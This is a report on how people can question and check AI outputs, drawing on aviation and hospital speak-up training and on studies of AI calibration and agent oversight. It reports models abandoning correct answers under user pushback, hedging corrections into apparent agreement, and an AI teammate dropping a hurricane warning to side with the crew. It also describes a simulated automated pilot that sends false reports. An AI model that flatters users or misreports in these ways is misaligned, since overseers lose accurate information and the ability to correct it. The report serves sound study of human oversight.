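### Stated confidence and hedging

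Confident wording may matter less than the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and that neither difference explained its advantage. Displaying a verdict with a confidence score has a clearer effect. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, this helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong.

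Hedging can hide an AI's disagreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often respond to a user's false statement with indirect corrections mixed with affirming phrases, and that the structure and phrasing of a correction affect how well it changes people's beliefs. An overseer who is wrong may therefore read the AI's objection as agreement. There is less evidence on whether people check an AI's answer more carefully when the AI hedges.

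Stated confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, so an AI system's wording is a limited guide to whether it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and stated its confidence accordingly.

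A high score for confidence ratings can also mislead. Saadat and Nemzer asked four models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then added the ratings for right answers and subtracted those for wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13,795 points. But it had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by rating every answer 100. Its score is therefore no evidence that its ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's score of 8,543 is more informative, because it required an average rating of 71 or less on wrong answers. Yet GPT-5.2 dropped over half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, so its replies to a challenge did not use the information in its confidence ratings.

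An AI system's confidence also carries some information on very hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and 87 survived an audit. When a conjecture it settled was paired at random with one it didn't, the model had given the settled one the higher chance about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates can help people decide which answers to check first, but they aren't accurate enough to justify leaving any unchecked.

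### Five ways to question an AI

A check gives independent evidence if the cause of the original error is unlikely to affect the check too. Common ways of challenging an AI differ widely in how much independent evidence they give.

| Challenge | What it adds | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Only the user's doubt | None, since the same model replies with its earlier answer in view |
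| Request for a checkable source | A place to look | Good, once a person opens a source that the AI did not write |
| Specific counterexample | A case that the answer has to fit | Good, if the overseer can work out the case without the AI |
| Fresh run without the earlier answer | A second attempt, free of the first conversation | Partial, because the model has the same training |
| Outside check | A record, measurement, calculation or expert | Usually the best |

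*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared several kinds of challenge on small open models. Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right at first. When the user said only that the answer seemed wrong, the model corrected 12 of its 81 errors and lost 71 of its 119 right answers. When the user stated the correct answer, it corrected 57 errors, but when the user stated a plausible wrong answer, it lost 77 right ones. If an overseer suggests an answer to a model like this, the model will usually repeat it, so its agreement does not confirm that the answer is right.

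Larger models can also give way to a bad argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. People therefore need counterexamples they can check without relying on the AI's agreement. The shop assistant can take 20% off £96 on a calculator, and the result counts against £96 whether or not the AI accepts it.

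Asking for a source helps only if the source contains the evidence. In Tran's experiments, a retrieved sentence that included the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors that remained after the question was repeated. A retrieved sentence without the answer corrected at most 16% of them and could make a model abandon correct answers. People who ask for a source should therefore look for the passage that states the claim.

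A fresh run removes the pressure of the conversation, but its value is harder to judge. It corrected none of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 persistent errors, but Tran had set the models to always choose the most likely next word, so the same question was almost certain to get the same answer. Ordinary chatbots' answers vary more. Suppose an AI gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and repeats the same mistake on 8 of them, while its right answers never change. A fresh run would reveal 2 of the errors, and the chance that an answer is wrong when both runs agree would fall only from 10% to about 8%.

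Randazzo's team recommends fact-checking outside the chat and using "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of others. Like any AI critic, a judge agent can miss errors if it shares the first system's mistakes. An outside check takes more effort, so an overseer can use the easier challenges to choose which answers to check, picking those that change between fresh runs or come without a source anyone can open. Answers that could do serious harm need the outside check even when the AI passes every other test.

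## Which methods carry over from human superiors to AI

Airlines and hospitals developed their training for people who have to challenge other people. The case for using it with AI systems rests on three premises:

1. Junior staff keep quiet because of certain causes, such as fear of the superior.
2. The training works by acting on those causes.
3. The same causes make people defer to AI.

If all three are true, the training should make people less deferential to AI, though not necessarily better at telling its wrong outputs from its right ones.

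The first premise has fair support. Anaesthesiologists in the Boston trial said that uncertainty, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions had kept them from speaking up. But people who never noticed a mistake can't give a reason for staying silent about it, so fear may explain less of the silence than people's own accounts suggest.

The second premise is less certain because the trials counted objections but did not establish why they became more common. A resident who has practised challenging consultants may find them less frightening, may have the words ready, or may have learned from the course that the hospital wants objections. Only the first explanation depends on having a frightening superior. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving all trainees the same course, then having half receive a wrong order from a senior doctor and half receive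 the same order from an AI system.

### Why people defer to a machine that cannot punish them

The third premise holds for only some causes. An AI system cannot ruin anyone's career, and people who work with one don't seem to treat it as a boss. *Working with Agentic ‘Teammates’ (2026)* found that workers were unsure where an AI agent belonged in the workplace hierarchy but were keen to keep authority over it. One worker said of decisions, "we're paid to make those".

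Uncertainty and respect for expertise still lead people to defer when the superior is an AI, and a confident AI may inspire more of both than a human does. Overseers can also feel responsible for the harm an objection does, which is a reason to defer that doesn't depend on rank. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), one participant who checked tests that an AI had given full marks felt bad about lowering a mark, because the student would have kept the points if nobody had intervened. Another felt safer because the AI shared responsibility for the outcome. These remarks come from only a few people.

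Inattention is another reason people fail to challenge AI, and making them more courageous won't fix it. The National Academies review cites studies in which alternating automated and manual work kept people more engaged during the manual periods and helped them retain their skills. This may help bored overseers more than assertiveness training would.

People can again become afraid to challenge an AI when a manager wants its answer followed. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that where AI systems managed people's work, workers said the systems' outputs were presumed correct. Human managers reinforced that presumption in scheduling and resource allocation. Some workers had also lost contact with the managers they used to ask for exceptions.

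The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth alleges that the company set targets to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1% of the length an algorithm had projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* describes an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which found that the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth had pressured employees to follow the algorithm. NaviHealth told STAT's reporters, Ross and Herman, that the tool was a guide and was "not used to make coverage determinations". If the allegations are true, an employee who doubted a projection faced pressure from managers much like the pressure a first officer faces from an intimidating captain.

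Social pressure can also make people reject good advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) cites evidence from hiring, radiology and pretrial courts that professionals underuse AI recommendations, and notes that colleagues can often see who follows the AI. A radiologist whose supervisors notice that they rarely disagree with the AI might override it to look independent. Assertiveness training could make this problem worse.

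### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

In 2018, researchers at NASA and San José State University proposed extending CRM to machines. Shively, Lachter and colleagues, in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, went through the skills that CRM teaches and asked what each would require when one member of the crew is a computer. They relied on two main ideas:

- *Two-way communication* lets the pilot question the automation, see the reasons for its suggestions and tell it things its sensors miss.
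- *Working agreements* specify in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, the automation may follow a route by itself, but must ask the pilot before continuing if it detects a hazard.

Much of the proposal by Shively and colleagues is about getting pilots to listen to the automation. They assume that a machine "will not fear speaking up" and ask how it could give an inattentive pilot the equivalent of a touch on the shoulder. An overseer who believes a confident AI too readily has the opposite problem. The proposal also requires that pilots be able to monitor the automation and examine its logic, but it is a concept paper and reports no trial.

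The assumption that AI systems feel no fear is probably correct, but they can still give way to their teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated ship heading towards a hurricane. The third mate had a rough plot of the danger but hesitated to wake the captain, who had been dismissive of an earlier call. The AI model Qwen 3.7 Max first gave reasons for calling the captain. It then sided with the others, who wanted to wait for the next forecast, even though the ship would be in hurricane-force winds by then. This is one transcript, but it suggests that an overseer cannot count on an AI teammate to press a concern.

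Airlines still have no established version of crew resource management (CRM) for AI. In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) argue that courses should explicitly train crews to challenge and verify AI outputs, but they say the industry has yet to build a framework for this. In 2022 the National Academies committee wrote that whether training designed for human teams suits teams that include AI "remains to be answered".

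*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial answer, though it did not test NASA's proposal. In the experiment, 30 teams flew a simulated drone. Each team had two participants and a pilot they believed was a computer, but who was really a researcher in another room following a script. Ten teams had basic training. Ten trained with a pilot that shared and requested information promptly, so that they would pick up the habit. The other ten learned that the pilot made mistakes and that they would need to be persistent with it, and saw it respond late once during practice.

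The pilot later misunderstood messages, applied wrong settings and, in a simulated hijacking, flew towards an enemy position while sending false reports. Teams that had practised prompt communication overcame more of these failures than teams with basic training (p = 0.024). The warned teams did no better than those with basic training, although they reported more trust in the pilot at the end. The only fault they had met in practice was a late reply, which was unlike most of the later failures. Their result therefore fits the evidence that practice helps mainly with the kind of failure people have practised.

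Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing CRM-style training with an AI teammate, and its results for communication training are encouraging. But Johnson and colleagues had instead predicted that the warning would help with the pilot's failures and the communication training with equipment faults, so the finding needs to be replicated. Several of the failures also required patience in getting a message through more than skill at spotting a plausible wrong answer.

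### Who spoke up to whom in intensive care

Hospital staff may also speak up more to one another when they have an AI system to consult. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 45 teams of four intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital as they treated a simulated patient. The AI was a ventilator that automatically adjusted the patient's breathing support, and everyone had used it for at least six months. Observers recorded each time someone consulted the ventilator or a colleague, and whether the next thing anyone did was object to what the team was saying or doing.

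In the better-performing half of the teams, objections followed a look at the ventilator more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09, where anything above 1.96 is statistically significant), but in the other half the pattern was not significant (z = 0.87). Objections were less likely than chance would predict after someone had consulted a colleague, though in the weaker teams this fell just short of significance. The two halves did not differ significantly in how often they spoke up overall.

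The clinicians were speaking up to each other, since the ventilator could not take part in a discussion. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people will challenge an AI. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that the ventilator made speaking up safer, because a nurse who cites it when contradicting a doctor risks less personal blame. They also warn that people who "hide behind the technology" may stop voicing doubts of their own.

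A simpler explanation is that a reading gives the team a number to compare with what it is doing, whereas people usually accept a colleague's answer. The study observed teams without assigning them to consult the ventilator or not, so it cannot show which explanation is right, or whether consulting the ventilator caused the objections at all. It also did not score whether each objection was correct. If the AI is wrong, staff who feel bolder when quoting it could spread its mistake.

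### The methods compared

In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the method in an experiment on people working with AI or older automation. "Inferred" means the verdict depends on the transfer argument or related evidence.

| Method | Cause it acts on | Evidence with humans | Evidence with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness training | Fear of the other person's reaction | More direct challenges in some simulator trials, no clear effect in others | Indirect: programmers recognised only 4 of the 43 defects they let through | Inferred: little use against the AI, more against a manager |
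| Challenge scripts | Not knowing what to do after a dismissal | Mixed results, with little evidence that gains last | Indirect: repeating a doubt can make a model drop a right answer | Inferred: keep the escalation, replace the repetition with a check |
| Leader training | Leaders who dismiss or discourage concerns | Some gains, mostly in surveys | Indirect: managers can make it costly to deviate from AI | Inferred: train the managers who receive objections |
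| Red-team cells | Nobody has the job of doubting the plan | Appointed critics help in experiments, but the case for cells rests on episodes | Indirect: an AI devil's advocate did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong predictions | Inferred: better for decisions about where to use AI than for single outputs |
| Practice with failures | Never having seen the system fail | The NTSB proposed deliberate pilot errors but reported no trial | Tested: the share missing the first silent failure fell from 80% to 18% | Carries the best support, but only for the failures practised |
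| Judging first | Anchoring on the answer already given | Groups whose members disagreed at the start chose better | Tested in a set of three designs: wrong AI choices fell from 64% to 48%, with some loss when the AI was right | Worth the time where errors are costly |

The two methods with direct evidence rely least on the argument that what works with human superiors carries over to AI, because neither requires the overseer to feel junior to anyone. The methods designed for dealing with rank could plausibly still help, but mainly with the part of the job that involves other people.

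Leader training is the clearest example of a method that does not carry over directly. A course can teach a captain to invite objections, but only developers can build the equivalent into an AI system. An employer can still train the manager who is told that the AI is wrong and the project will be late. Even in aviation, leader training needs improvement. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which many first officers hesitated to speak up when they did not feel safe doing so. The research concluded that current crew resource management (CRM) gives captains too few practical tools for changing that.

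A red-team cell has similar value at the organisational level. It could ask why a company expects reviewers to check 200 AI outputs an hour, or what evidence supports the claim that they catch errors. Individual reviewers can seldom change the workload or the claim, however well they challenge the AI.

### A two-challenge rule for an agent

The hospital version of the two-challenge rule requires people to repeat a concern, which makes sense with a busy surgeon who may not have heard it. An AI agent has usually received the message the first time, and its reply to a repeated doubt is poor evidence of whether it is right. The second challenge to an AI should therefore ask for a check that would settle the question.

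Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. The agent requests permission to delete 4,100 accounts, but the overseer expected about 1,200. The rule could then run as follows:

1. **State the concern.** "This would delete 4,100 accounts. I expected about 1,200."
2. **Demand a named check.** "Change nothing yet. Give me a read-only query that counts accounts on your list with a login in the past two years, or with no login date." The overseer reads the query, runs it and decides beforehand that the count must be zero.
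3. **Pause and escalate.** If the count is above zero, the result is unclear or the agent offers only reassurance, the overseer withdraws its permission to change the database. The overseer then calls the person responsible for the database, who has the authority to stop the work. Nothing resumes until that person decides.

A count of 2,900 would suggest that the agent had mistaken missing dates for old ones and was about to delete the accounts of people who had just signed up. A count of zero would mean that, as far as the records show, all 4,100 accounts fit the instruction and the overseer's estimate was wrong. The overseer should then drop the objection, although the original rule does not say so explicitly. They still need to confirm that somebody can restore the accounts before approving the deletion.

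The rule works better if the organisation prepares for it. A working agreement of the kind NASA's researchers described could require the agent to stop before changing live records and state how many it will affect. It could also name the person to call and a substitute. Shively and colleagues describe a cockpit routine called *verbalize, verify, monitor*, in which one pilot announces an action, another confirms it and both watch the result. The overseer of an AI agent should also monitor the result, by counting the accounts again after the deletion to check that exactly 4,100 are gone.

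The third step has to involve someone outside the conversation. In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, a hijacked pilot sent false reports. Teams could solve the problem only by contacting a separate intelligence channel, because asking the pilot where it was going would have produced another false answer. The pause should likewise be a control that works without the agent's cooperation.

This version of the rule is inferred from several kinds of evidence and has not been tested. An employer could test it in a copy of the database by mixing harmful commands with safe ones that look surprising. Overseers who stop the harmful commands but also escalate most of the safe ones would need better checks rather than more encouragement to speak up.

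### When the AI is the better judge

A critic might object that this training teaches people to interfere with a system that knows more than they do. Recent results in physics support the objection. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their own work, they found subtle errors, and Astra had been right in every such case.

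An expert with the power to override Astra would have replaced correct answers with incorrect ones. The experts rechecked when they disagreed with Astra rather than simply deferring to it, and ended up with corrected solutions and better evidence of how reliable Astra was.

In the same study, Astra wrongly declared two of the problems impossible to solve when it had no web search. Anyone who deferred to it would have abandoned them. An expert who asked which step made a problem impossible would at least have had something to examine.

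People can sometimes find an error in work they couldn't do themselves. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a published paper even though the question specified different data. A careful reader could have noticed the mismatch without solving the equations. People may also have information the AI lacks. In an example from Shively and colleagues, a pilot choosing an airport in a medical emergency may have more information about nearby hospitals than the automation does.

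Still, a check has to be good to improve on a very accurate AI. Take yes-or-no questions on which the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If they investigate every disagreement, and the check picks the right side with probability q, they beat the AI alone only when:

q > a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

For a person who is right 80% of the time, the check must be right in more than 83% of disagreements with an AI that is 95% accurate, and in more than 92% with one that is 98% accurate. Looking up a record or running a decisive test will often meet that threshold, but overriding by instinct will fall far short. The overseer can lower the risk further by keeping the AI's answer whenever a check is inconclusive.

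That default suits answers that somebody can correct later. Before an irreversible action, an inconclusive check is a reason to pause even when the AI is probably right, because deleting the wrong accounts, for example, could do far more harm than waiting an hour to delete old ones. When an output is easy to reverse and the AI has a good record on similar work, accepting it without a challenge is often better and leaves more time for the checks that matter.
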